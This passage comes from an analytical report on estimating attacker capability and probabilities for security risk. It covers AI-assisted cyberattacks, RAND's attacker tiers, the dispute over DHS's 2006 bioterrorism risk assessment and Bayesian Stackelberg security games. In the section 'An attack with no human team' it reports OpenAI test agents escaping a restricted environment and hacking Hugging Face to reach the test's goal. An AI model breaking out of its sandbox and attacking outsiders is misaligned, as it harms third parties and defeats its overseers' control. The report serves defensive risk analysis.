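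The attacker got in through weak passwords and login pages left open to the internet, and mostly failed at anything harder. According to AWS, the attacker couldn't debug failed attacks and moved on to easier victims when a network was well protected. AI raised the number of attempts far more than it raised the chance of success against a good defence. RAND classifies each operation rather than the attacker's total output, so in its terms this may still be a long series of low-category operations. This attacker would pose little threat to a company with well-protected model weights, but a serious one to a small firm with a weak password.

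Amazon could reconstruct the campaign in detail because the attacker had left plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a public server. A more careful attacker with the same AI tools might have left much less evidence of using AI or of having little skill.

South Korean police arrested a 32-year-old man and six alleged accomplices over the theft of 8.2 million personal records, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that the group allegedly broke into about 90 organisations over 13 months, including 60 in the 44 days after the alleged ringleader started using an AI coding agent and Artex, a system that carries out test attacks by itself. Seoul police said that an attack on this scale used to require a whole hacking group.

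If the other 30 or so break-ins were spread over the previous year, the rate rose about 16-fold. That is far more than the 1.4-fold speed-up among technical participants in RAND's hacking trial, although the trial used older AI and measured the time for one task. A before-and-after comparison of one group is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because the suspects may also have worked longer hours, or police may have found the recent break-ins more easily. Only 15 organisations had reported damage by the time of the announcement, so a count based on victims' reports would have missed about five out of six.

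The alleged ringleader's background also makes him hard to classify. He studied art and sport and told police that he learned hacking from YouTube and blogs, but he had carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022. Whether he counts as a novice depends on whether a study classifies people by their degrees or their work experience.

The strongest evidence that AI changes what attackers can do, and not just how much they do, comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One French-speaking political activist used Claude against 42 organisations, including European parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and it worked on at least four sites. RAND's 2024 scores gave a lone professional a 20 to 40% chance of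 finding and exploiting such a flaw, and an amateur at most 20%. The case shows what one person can now do with AI, but it is weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed, because Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled the activist was before using it.

Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The apparent conflict with Amazon's findings is partly about what counts as sophisticated. Anthropic also found that the methods were mostly familiar, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. The combination of speed, scale and custom tools had previously required a team. Anthropic warns that it picked its most notable cases, so they can't show how often attackers exceed their tier.

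### When skill no longer identifies the attacker

The quality of an attack is now an unreliable clue to who was behind it, according to Anthropic, though investigators have traditionally used it as one. After the attacks on Korean banks, police didn't know whether they were looking for an individual or an organised group. Anthropic investigated another group that found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month, and identified two of its members as undergraduates. In RAND's table, even an experienced criminal team scored only 2 out of 5 for having a large stock of such flaws.

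This can make state attacks look more common than they are, while missed operations make them look rarer. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 detected attacks, 990 by individuals and ten by states. If AI makes 5% of the individuals' attacks look like a state's work, an analyst who sorts by sophistication will count about 60 state attacks instead of ten. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, because their sizes depend on unrelated things.

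An analyst can use other evidence, such as the choice of victims, what the attacker does with stolen data, or the language of the attacker's notes. Anthropic suggests that intent now separates states from criminals better than sophistication does. Knowing the intent may help investigators after an attack, but it's less useful for planning a defence. RAND's categories are meant to describe what an attacker can do, and a defender who knows that an attacker wants money still doesn't know whether the attacker can get through four layers of security.

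### An attack with no human team

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous system of agents carried out from start to finish, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The company didn't know at first who was responsible, but OpenAI then announced that the agents were its own. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment with restricted internet access, and that the models got out and attacked Hugging Face to achieve the test's goal.

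One of Hugging Face's founders had suspected a leading AI company because the agents were so sophisticated. He was right about where the attack came from, but he couldn't have told from their sophistication alone that it was an accident.

This case fits no row in a table of human attackers. The tier population, *N*, counts actors who would attempt an attack, but OpenAI had not set out to attack anyone. Halstead and Righetti's willingness factor is also hard to apply, since the agents acted without anyone being willing to attack. It isn't obvious what to count instead, because the event involved one company, more than one model and many running agents.

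One workable unit is the run, meaning one occasion when someone gives an agent a task. The expected number of attempts is the number of runs multiplied by the share in which the agent attacks an outsider. For example, 100,000 runs a month with an attack in one run out of 10,000 gives ten expected attempts a month. The developer knows the number of runs and can search the logs for attacks. It can also measure the share by repeating a task thousands of times in a sealed environment, which is not possible with a criminal gang. The result applies to real use only if the agents behave the same way there, and a new model needs a new measurement.

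The assumption that attempts are independent is especially doubtful for agents, because copies of one model have the same knowledge and habits. If one copy finds a way out, others probably will too, so ten attempts by ten copies may be closer to one independent attempt than to ten.

In the Hugging Face case, unlike the others, no human attacker chose the target, but the same kind of system is useful to someone who does want to attack. Hugging Face expects such systems to make broad, patient campaigns easier to run. The Korean police case suggests this is already happening on a smaller scale.

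### People, months and dollars when AI does the work

RAND defines its attacker categories mainly by staff, time and budget, from one person with $1,000 to 1,000 people with $1 billion. In 2024 these were reasonable proxies for capability, because an attack needed skilled labour, which was expensive. They are less reliable when AI provides the labour.

AI agents affect headcount most directly. One person who directs 50 agents is still one person by RAND's definition. Counting the agents as staff doesn't solve the problem, because an agent may do some tasks faster than an expert and fail completely at others.

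It has also become harder to judge how much an attacker's available time matters. Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Against a target vulnerable to such methods, an attacker with several months may now have little advantage over one with several days. The extra time could still matter a lot for an attack that involves getting a spy hired.

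Attackers can do more with the same budget as AI becomes cheaper and better. The Dutch cybersecurity agency tested Artex, the system from the Korean case, in a laboratory. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that Artex took over an outdated server for two euros. At that price, the weakest attacker in RAND's table could afford several hundred attempts. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites. The headline gives the cost as 50 dollars. An outdated server is an easy target, so these prices don't apply to a well-defended company. Some attackers don't pay for the AI at all. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, at the expense of the theft victims.

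Other parts of RAND's definitions are much less outdated. AI doesn't give a lone hacker a government's legal protection, the power to intercept a country's communications, or people who can break into a building. These advantages still separate the two highest categories from the rest. The tiers are therefore least reliable for purely digital attacks, which RAND's experts had found easiest to agree on, and more reliable for attacks that need spies or burglars.

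### Redefining or re-estimating the tiers

One way to keep the tiers useful is to define them by what attackers can achieve instead of what resources they have. A tier might consist of everyone who can find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-maintained software and stay undetected for a month, whether they use ten experts or one AI system. This definition is closer to what a defender needs to know, and a company can test whether its defences stop such an attack. Halstead and Righetti define elite exploits in a similar way, by what the attack code can do instead of who writes it.

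The drawback is that the uncertainty moves from the success probability to the tier population. If a new model lets 5,000 more people find such flaws, the definition stays the same but *N* rises by 5,000, and someone has to notice the increase. An analyst could previously estimate *N* roughly from the number of people with a certain job or training, but there is no similar count for a tier defined by results. The definition also can't include the final outcome. If a tier meant "attackers who can steal these weights", its success probability would be close to 100% by definition and wouldn't measure the strength of the defence.

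The alternative is to keep the definitions fixed and re-estimate the success probabilities each year. RAND's method allows this because its scores describe only current feasibility. The tier for one person with $1,000 would then always cover the same kind of person, and a rise in its score would measure how much more dangerous that person had become. With a results-based tier, the same change would appear as more attackers in the tier. Both methods can give the same total risk if the analyst applies them consistently.

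But a year may be too long. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and doubles every four months, it reaches 8% after a year, eight times the original estimate. The results of RAND's hacking trial became outdated even faster.

Estimates for the lower tiers can be updated quickly and cheaply. A company could give the latest AI agent 1,000 dollars and several days to attack a copy of its own network, and repeat the test whenever a much better model appears. The Dutch test was a small version of this. The company should record the model and the date with each result, because "one person with 1,000 dollars and the best public model of December 2026" describes an attacker much more precisely than "amateur". SaferAI's risk models similarly treat AI capability as a separate input.

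The same method can't keep the highest tiers up to date, because a company can buy the AI a criminal would use but not one that a state keeps secret.

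## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and the dispute over adversary probabilities

Tests and records reveal little about the most capable attackers, so analysts who want probabilities for them have to ask experts. The US government did this on a large scale in the 2000s to estimate the risk of bioterrorism. A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. For its 2006 assessment, DHS collected experts' probability estimates for each step of an attack, including the attackers' own choices.

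In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS corrected it. DHS wrote a long rebuttal, and people from both sides continued the argument in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

### Seventeen stages, each with a probability

DHS took its method, probabilistic risk assessment, from the nuclear industry. Engineers map the ways a reactor could fail in an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever more than one thing could happen. They estimate the probability of each step, then multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that failure.

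According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the 2008 review, the DHS tree had 17 stages. In the first few, a group started work on an attack, then chose one of eight types of target and one of 28 biological agents. Later stages covered acquiring, producing and transporting the agent, and the attack itself. Five of the 17 stages concerned whether the authorities stopped or noticed the attack, and the attackers decided the outcome of the other 12.

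Each path through the tree is one scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. The risk from an agent is then:

risk = the sum, over all paths that use the agent, of the path's probability × the expected deaths

For a given agent, a typical path had a probability of about one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. Each path therefore added almost nothing to the total risk, but anthrax alone had more than 35 million paths.

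DHS sorted attackers into four categories: international terrorist groups, state-supported groups, domestic groups, and individuals or small groups. The slides attached to its rebuttal (DHS 2008) describe a rate for each category at which its members begin work on attacks. Analysts estimated these rates from past incidents worldwide and from intelligence. Each rate is the product of the tier population and the attempt rate, *N* × *a*. Dividing each category's rate by the total would give a type distribution, but DHS left the figures out of the slides because the subject was sensitive.

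The attacker's category directly affected 10 of the 16 later stages, but it had no direct effect on the chance that the authorities would stop the group during production or the attack. At the moment of attack, the authorities were as likely to stop a state-supported group as a lone individual, which is hard to believe.

Intelligence specialists roughly ranked the agents by how likely an attacker was to choose them, based mainly on how familiar each agent was. The contractor Battelle, which supplied most of the assessment's experts, made a second ranking on technical grounds. DHS raised the score from the first ranking to the power of 0.6 and the score from the second to the power of 0.4, then multiplied them. The resulting probability is a weighted combination of two opinions, so nobody could check it by counting past attacks.

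### What the reviewers rejected

The committee thought probabilities of this kind could describe storms and valve failures, but not attackers who watch their opponent and adjust. It wrote that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

In one of its examples, scientists discover that an agent is far deadlier than anyone thought. The expected deaths in the model would rise, but the probability that terrorists choose this agent would stay the same. DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and the likely consequences when they gave their estimates. This may well be true, but after such a discovery the estimates would be out of date until DHS asked the analysts again.

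The committee also objected that DHS reported each agent's risk only as a share of the total. If better detectors and quarantine cut the deaths from every agent by two thirds, none of the reported results would change. DHS replied that senior officials had asked for relative risks. Shares can help officials compare agents, but they can't show whether the country spends too much or too little on biodefence overall.

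The committee's own advice would have left a similar gap, because the committee wanted DHS to drop the first stage, the rate at which groups begin attacks. Without that rate, the model could support only claims about the harm an attack would cause if one occurred. DHS would also have had to move its four attacker categories elsewhere in the tree.

The committee also disputed DHS's formula for repeated attacks. If a group has a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, it will carry out ten on average, including the first. The committee found that DHS's formula gave 1.25 and that a later correction gave 91. DHS admitted to only one real mathematical mistake in the assessment and said it hadn't affected the results. The committee added that even a correct formula would be of little use, because the government's response to a first attack would change every probability in the tree.

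### Why fixed probabilities can mislead

Many US security assessments multiply threat (the probability of an attack) by vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). Cox (2008) criticised this formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, partly because it ignores correlations between the three factors. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, extended the criticism to expert probabilities for attackers' choices in general. Brown had been a member of the committee. The argument runs as follows:

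1. Attackers gather information before they choose, and some of it is information the defender doesn't have.
2. Attackers can also learn about the defence, so a change in the defence can change their choice.
3. A probability that experts fix in advance reflects only what the experts know and the defence they have in mind.
4. A defender who ranks attacks by such probabilities may therefore protect against a choice that the attacker will no longer make.

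Brown and Cox give an example with two possible attacks. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, which reduces the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split it, which reduces the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

The table gives the expected deaths for three kinds of attacker. The first two come from Brown and Cox's example, and the third is a variation on it.

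| Defence | Attacker always chooses B | Attacker first finds out whether B will work | Attacker sees the defence and chooses the plan with more expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 600,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 300,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 120,000 |

Experts who know only that B is twice as likely to succeed will expect the attacker to choose B, recommend spending the whole budget on B, and predict 60,000 deaths. But an attacker who can find out in advance that B would fail will switch to A, which is unprotected. Protecting only B then leads to 180,000 expected deaths, and splitting the budget is better.

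The error is larger if the attacker can see the defence and wants to kill as many people as possible. Such an attacker switches to A as soon as the defender protects B, and the expected deaths are then five times the prediction. Any fixed probability above 80% for B is enough to cause this mistake, because the calculation then favours spending everything on B.

The result depends on how much the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox point out that if research could only move the estimate for B to 40% or 80%, and the estimate for A to 25% or 35%, the attacker would always choose B. The defender would then be right to spend everything on B, as long as the attacker cares only about success. The example shows that using fixed probabilities can lead a defender to protect the wrong place, but not that it usually does.

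Timing can cause a similar error through the kind of correlation that Cox describes. Suppose a defence fails against 10% of attacks on nine days out of ten, and against 90% on the tenth day, when half the guards are away. The average failure rate is 18%, but an attacker who waits for the tenth day has a 90% chance of success. An analyst who multiplies the probability of an attack by 18% will underestimate the risk from this attacker by a factor of five.

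An attacker might use the defender's own analysis. If a group always avoids the attacks that the defender ranks as most likely, any accurate ranking becomes wrong once the group has read it. Keeping the analysis secret prevents this, but attackers can still do their own research or look at the defences.

### Mixing strong and weak attackers

Another of Brown and Cox's examples, in which all the figures are invented, concerns attacker tiers directly. A defender has records of two types of attack but doesn't know that some of the attackers were elite and others ordinary.

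| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works about twice as often as attack A for each group. In the bottom row, A looks about four times as likely to succeed as B only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. The defender sees only that row and so strengthens the defences against A. If the new defences push everyone towards B and the success rates stay the same, the overall share of successful attacks will rise from 29% to about 49%.

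Brown and Cox use this example to argue against the threat formula, but it is also a good argument for sorting attackers into tiers. A defender who had the top two rows would see that B was the greater weakness. Those rows are hard to get because someone has to work out who was behind each attack. The elite figure for B also comes from only 11 attacks, so in a real case it would be very uncertain.

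### The case for estimating them anyway

DHS asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to respond to the committee. DHS attached their May 2008 note, along with other documents, to its rebuttal. In 2010 they repeated the note's central claims in *Risk Analysis* with three co-authors, including DHS's manager for the assessment.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt accept that attack probabilities are by far the hardest part of the calculation. But officials still have to divide their budgets, and experts can often compare two attacks even when they can't put a reliable probability on either. For example, many would agree that terrorists are more likely to use a radiological device than a nuclear one, because radiological devices are easier to make.

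Ezell and von Winterfeldt respond to the problem of adaptation by arguing that all probabilities are conditional on what people know at the time. Analysts can start with today's defences and today's terrorists, and estimate again when the defences change. Ezell and von Winterfeldt cite an earlier study of whether to protect airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, which used decision trees to account for the protection deterring some terrorists from trying.

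In principle, this solves the problem in the first example. Against the attacker in the last column, the experts would give A a probability of 100% if the defender protects only B, and 0% if the defender splits the budget. With these probabilities, the calculation correctly favours splitting.

In practice, reconsidering the probabilities for each new defence is a lot of work. The 2006 model drew on more than 3,000 probability distributions, and experts would have to revisit many of them each time. They would have to do this before anyone chose a defence, since the analysis is meant to compare the options. DHS could do this for two or three plans, but probably not for hundreds of combinations of vaccines, detectors and border checks.

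Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven prominent risk experts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about using them alone and wanted to supplement them with other methods. This is evidence that experts did not all share the committee's view of the general method. It doesn't show that the 2006 assessment was sound, which some of the seven may not have been familiar with.

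In a letter to the journal, Ezell and a colleague argued that intelligence analysts obviously take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of what they don't know. But analysts can allow for their own ignorance. If they know that the attacker can test plan B, but not what the test will show, they can assign probabilities of 60% to plan B and 40% to plan A. Brown and Cox calculate the same figures, which lead to the right defence.

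When the defender doesn't know the attacker's sources of information, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. Across the three attackers in the table, the worst result is 144,000 deaths if the defender splits the budget and 300,000 if the defender protects only B. With this method, the defender doesn't need probabilities for the attacker's choice, but still needs the chance that each plan succeeds and the number of people it would kill.

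Brown and Cox also cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 finding that experts' predictions of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. If experts predict terrorism as poorly, estimating a separate probability for each defence won't help, because all of the estimates will be poor.

### Attackers who always choose the worst

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the National Research Council's review, suggests three replacements for DHS's method. The first keeps most of the event tree but has the attacker always choose the branch with the greatest expected damage. In the second, the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and does as much damage as possible, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. The third is a game that analysts solve many times with randomly drawn payoffs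 to count how often each decision is best.

DHS objected that the first two assume attackers know which choices will kill the most people. Even the US government, with far better models, can't always predict this. Attackers act on the damage they expect to cause, and DHS had no data on those expectations.

The committee accepted that planning for the worst attack is very conservative. If terrorists have some other aim, or misjudge the consequences, they will do less damage than the model predicts. The result is useful as an upper limit on the harm, but a government that relies on it could spend most of its money on stopping the deadliest attack even though the groups it faces would never try it.

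### Deriving the probabilities from aims and means

David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks took a middle position in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). The defender still uses a probability for each possible attack, but calculates it from a model of the attacker's decision instead of asking experts for it directly. In outline, the method has four steps:

1. The defender lists the attacker's options and describes how the attacker would choose between them, given certain aims, resources and beliefs about success.
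2. The defender doesn't know the real aims, resources and beliefs, so experts give a range of possibilities for each, with probabilities.
3. A computer draws one possible attacker at random, works out which attack that attacker would prefer against a given defence, and repeats this thousands of times.
4. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is the probability of that attack against that defence. The defender repeats the calculation for each defence and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

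In symbols, if *a* stands here for an attack and *d* for a defence:

*P*(*a* given *d*) = the probability that *a* has the highest expected value for the attacker when the defence is *d*

Brown and Cox's two plans illustrate this. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 70% chance that the attacker just wants an attack to succeed, and a 30% chance that the attacker wants as many deaths as possible. If the defender protects only B, the first kind of attacker still chooses B and the second switches to A, so the probability of an attack on A is 30%. If the defender splits the budget, both choose B and the probability of an attack on A is zero. Protecting only B leads to 132,000 expected deaths, while splitting leads to 120,000. Splitting is better as long as the chance of the second kind of attacker is above 25%.

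Adversarial risk analysis addresses the main complaint on each side. It calculates the probability of each attack, which changes with the defence, as the committee wanted. As DHS wanted, it models attackers as acting on their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the damage. The committee's game with random payoffs is similar but varies only the damage and costs, whereas adversarial risk analysis also varies what the attacker wants and believes.

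The 30% is still an expert's opinion, and a wrong figure can lead to the wrong defence. But evidence about aims is easier to find than evidence about a particular future choice. For instance, the committee cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual to support its view that the group wanted to do as much damage as possible. Experts can also use one estimate of an attacker's aims to evaluate every defence, without answering thousands of new questions each time a plan changes.

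The method is harder to apply when attackers also try to predict the defender. The defender then has to estimate what the attacker believes about the defender's aims, and perhaps what the attacker thinks the defender believes. Analysts have to stop somewhere, usually where they have no more evidence. The defender can add "no attack" to the attacker's options to allow for deterrence, but this requires estimating how attractive doing nothing is to a terrorist.

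### What DHS changed

DHS planned several changes for its 2008 assessment, including a wider pool of experts and more economic modelling. In the 2006 version, attackers always chose a target before an agent. For 2008, DHS planned to ask experts about both orders and combine the answers. It also adopted a different scale for relative risk, but acknowledged that the new scale hid the absolute size of the risk, as the old one had.

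These changes improved how DHS asked experts about attackers' choices, but the choices remained an input to the assessment. DHS said it had planned and budgeted for work on decision models in the 2009 financial year. After the review came out, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments, which left it to decide which ones qualified.

The National Academies' broader *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more favorable to the basic approach, calling threat, vulnerability and consequences a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking down risk. It described risk as a function of the three, not necessarily their product, which allows for the correlations that Cox had said the formula ignored.

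In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* that DHS had spent at least 70 million dollars on more than 20 assessments of these risks. The assessments had directly informed only two of DHS's 12 response plans for such attacks. A response plan covers what happens after an attack, so planners can do much of their work with conditional estimates of the damage. The probabilities of attackers' choices matter more to officials who decide which attacks to prepare for.

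## Security games that need a probability for each attacker type

Adversarial risk analysis predicts an attacker's choice from the attacker's goals. When the method appeared in 2009, police at Los Angeles airport were already using software based on a simpler version of the idea. The software starts from a short list of attacker types with known aims and calculates what each type would do against a given defence. The probability of an attack therefore changes with the defence, which avoids the main objection to fixed adversary probabilities, but someone still has to estimate how likely each attacker type is.

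### How the game works

Researchers call the model a Bayesian Stackelberg game. Heinrich von Stackelberg described competition between a leading firm and a follower in 1934, and "Bayesian" refers to the probabilities for the follower's type. In security, the defender leads:

1. The defender commits to a plan, *x*. The plan is usually random, so it gives each arrangement of guards a probability instead of fixing one in advance.
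2. An attacker of some type, *θ*, arrives. The defender doesn't know the type, only the type distribution *μ*, in which *μ*(*θ*) is the probability of type *θ*.
3. The attacker has studied the plan and knows its probabilities, but not where the guards are today. It chooses the attack with the highest expected value for itself, which is its best response.
4. The defender works through this reasoning in advance and picks the plan with the highest expected payoff.

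In symbols, the defender chooses *x* to maximise:

expected payoff = the sum, over all types *θ*, of *μ*(*θ*) × the defender's payoff when type *θ* makes its best response to *x*

In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note that *μ* may express the defender's beliefs or come from observing a population of attackers.

The usual convention is that an attacker choosing between two equally good attacks picks the one the defender prefers. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) explains that this is reasonable because the defender can generally change the plan very slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers that attack.

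### A criminal and a state

An invented example shows how much the type distribution matters. A company has two targets and one security team. The team covers target 1 with probability *x* and target 2 with probability 1 − *x*. The attacker is either a criminal, who values the targets at 4 and 1, or a state, which values them at 1 and 4. If the attacked target is covered, the attack fails and neither side loses anything. If it is uncovered, the company loses 10 to the criminal or 100 to the state.

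The criminal can expect 4 × (1 − *x*) from target 1 and *x* from target 2, so it attacks target 1 as long as *x* is no more than 0.8. The state can expect 1 − *x* from target 1 and 4*x* from target 2, so it attacks target 2 as long as *x* is at least 0.2. Between those limits, if *q* is the probability that the attacker is the state:

expected loss = (1 − *q*) × 10 × (1 − *x*) + *q* × 100 × *x*

Raising *x* helps against the criminal but hurts against the state. The loss changes linearly with *x* between 0.2 and 0.8, so the best plan is at one of those two values. Values outside this range are worse because both attackers then attack the same poorly covered target.

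| Plan | Loss if criminal | Loss if state | Expected loss, *q* = 1% | *q* = 8% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0.8 | 2 | 80 | 2.78 | 8.24 | 9.80 | 41 |
| *x* = 0.2 | 8 | 20 | 8.12 | 8.96 | 9.20 | 14 |

The two plans are equally good when *q* is 1/11, or about 9.1%. The company should mostly cover target 1 if *q* is lower and target 2 if it is higher.

A rough probability can settle the decision if its whole range lies on one side of the threshold. Two analysts who put the state's probability at 1% and 8% would recommend the same plan despite differing by a factor of eight, while analysts who say 8% and 10% would recommend opposite plans even though their estimates are close. If every estimate the company takes seriously falls between 0.1% and 5%, spending money to narrow that range would not help with this choice.

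The same rough range isn't enough to determine the size of the risk, because with the better plan, the expected loss per attack is three times as high at 8% as at 1%. The number of attacks doesn't affect the choice of plan, because it multiplies the losses from both plans equally.

An estimate on the wrong side of the threshold adds little to the expected loss if the true probability is close to the threshold. At 8% the wrong plan adds 0.72, and at 10% it adds 0.6, less than a tenth of the total in both cases. A confident estimate that is far too low adds much more. If the analysts say 1% and the true probability is 50%, the company's expected loss per attack is 41, when the right plan would have reduced it to 14.

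The threshold also depends on the damage estimates. If a successful attack by the state caused damage of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 1/101, just under 1%. The analysts who said 1% and 8% would still agree, but they would now both want to cover target 2.

All this assumes that attackers can study the plan. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that some won't be able to, especially if the security measures are hard to see and nobody inside will talk. They prove that in many security games with a single attacker type, the defender loses nothing by preparing for an observant attacker, although this can fail if the attacker can hit several targets at once. If neither attacker in the example can see the plan and each goes for its favourite target, the company should cover one target all the time, but the threshold for switching is still 1/11.

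### Checkpoints, dogs and air marshals

Police at Los Angeles airport began using the program ARMOR in August 2007 to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and later where to send bomb-sniffing dogs. They had previously alternated their checkpoints, so anyone who watched for long enough could predict them. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the game the program uses. Its attacker types differ in ability, money and aims, and each can attack by any of the roads or not attack.

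Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) say in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that experts supplied the payoffs, drawing on intelligence about possible attackers because nobody could ask the attackers themselves. In their example, the attacker types are a well-financed, hard-core attacker, with a 20% chance, and an amateur, with an 80% chance. Officers can change such probabilities when new intelligence arrives, but the paper describes no procedure for estimating them, so they are best read as the officers' beliefs.

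Pita and colleagues tested how much these beliefs matter. With two attacker types and two checkpoints, they varied the probability of one type and recalculated the plan each time. The plan changed noticeably only when that probability was below 10% or above 90%, so officers who couldn't decide whether terrorists were 20% or 60% of their adversaries could have used the same schedule. This is probably because both types found similar roads attractive, whereas the criminal and the state in the example above want opposite things.

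This result is less reassuring for thefts of model weights, because the attackers who matter most are probably rare. If a state makes 1% or 0.02% of the attempts, its probability falls in the range where the airport's plan did change.

In Pita and colleagues' simulations, three dog teams placed by ARMOR did better than six placed uniformly at random. On one day, the defender scored 1.37 with ARMOR's three teams and −1.47 with the six random ones. The simulations use the same payoffs that produced the plan, so they measure how good the plan is if the experts are right. At the airport itself, police found four drug-related offences at checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, but Jain and colleagues warn that the number of checkpoints wasn't constant. Even a perfectly controlled count of drug offences wouldn't measure the share of the airport's adversaries who are terrorists.

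The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on flights, began limited use of a related program called IRIS in October 2009. *IRIS* (Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, 2009) describes a game with one kind of attacker, so it needs no probabilities for attacker types. The difficulty was setting the payoffs, because one week of flights in a test region came to 2,571, and each flight needed four payoff values, 10,284 in all. The researchers instead asked for 114 values for attributes such as origin, destination and passenger numbers, and calculated each flight's payoffs from those.

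The calculation follows a threat, vulnerability and consequence model, so the payoffs can include a judgement about how likely an attack is. In ARMOR, officers who think an attack on a particular target is likely can similarly raise that target's payoff, and the program will send more guards there. This may be sensible when there is a specific warning, but it reintroduces a guess about the attacker's choice as an input, where it is harder to notice than in a column of probabilities.

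### Script kiddies and database hackers

In computer defence, the plan might be a rule for changing how a system is set up. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, built a web application that can run in two programming languages and on two databases, which makes four versions. If the defender switches between versions at random, an attacker who has prepared for one may face another. The defender has to choose how often to use each version.

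The researchers defined three attacker types and matched them with known software flaws from a US government database:

| Type | Probability | Attacks available |
|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie | 15% | 34 |
| Database hacker | 35% | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | 50% | 48 |

The researchers took the attacks from public records, but got the probabilities from someone they call a domain expert. They concede that the assumption that the distribution "can be accurately specified is a strong one". The best plan used only two of the four versions, each half the time, and gave the defender a score of −3.25, compared with −5 for using all four equally.

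To see how much an error would matter, Sengupta and colleagues varied each type's probability from zero to double its original value, adjusted the other two to compensate, and compared the original plan with the best plan for the new probabilities. Errors about the database hacker and the mainstream hacker made no difference, but the defender could not safely underestimate the probability of the script kiddie, the least skilled of the three. The test measures whether a type changes the plan, so even a very dangerous attacker has no effect on the result if they would do the same thing anyway.

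Doubling the 15% probability of script kiddies gives only 30%, so the test didn't cover cases in which they are the majority. It also can't show the effect of omitting a type, such as state attackers, because doubling a probability of zero changes nothing. A defender who uses this kind of test should add any type left out for lack of data and work out how high its probability would have to be to change the plan.

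Park and Dagher (2025), in *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, let the type distribution change during an attack. Their defender places honeypots, decoy machines that expose anyone who enters them, in a network. Attackers differ in skill, which determines the methods they can use and so the routes they can take. The defender starts with a probability for each type and updates it with Bayes' rule whenever the intrusion detection system reports something:

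new probability of a type = its old probability × the chance that this type would cause the report ÷ the overall chance of the report

Suppose the company in the earlier example starts with a 1% probability that its attacker is the state rather than the criminal. It then detects an intruder using an unknown software flaw. If the state uses such flaws in half its attacks and the criminal in one out of 100 (these figures are also invented), the state's probability rises to about 34%. That is far above the threshold, so the company should switch its cover to target 2.

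If AI tools now let criminals use such flaws in one of every ten attacks, the same observation raises the probability that the attacker is a state to only about 5%, and the company should stay with target 1. Updating makes the company less dependent on the starting probability, but it requires current estimates of how each attacker type behaves.

### How hard the games are to solve

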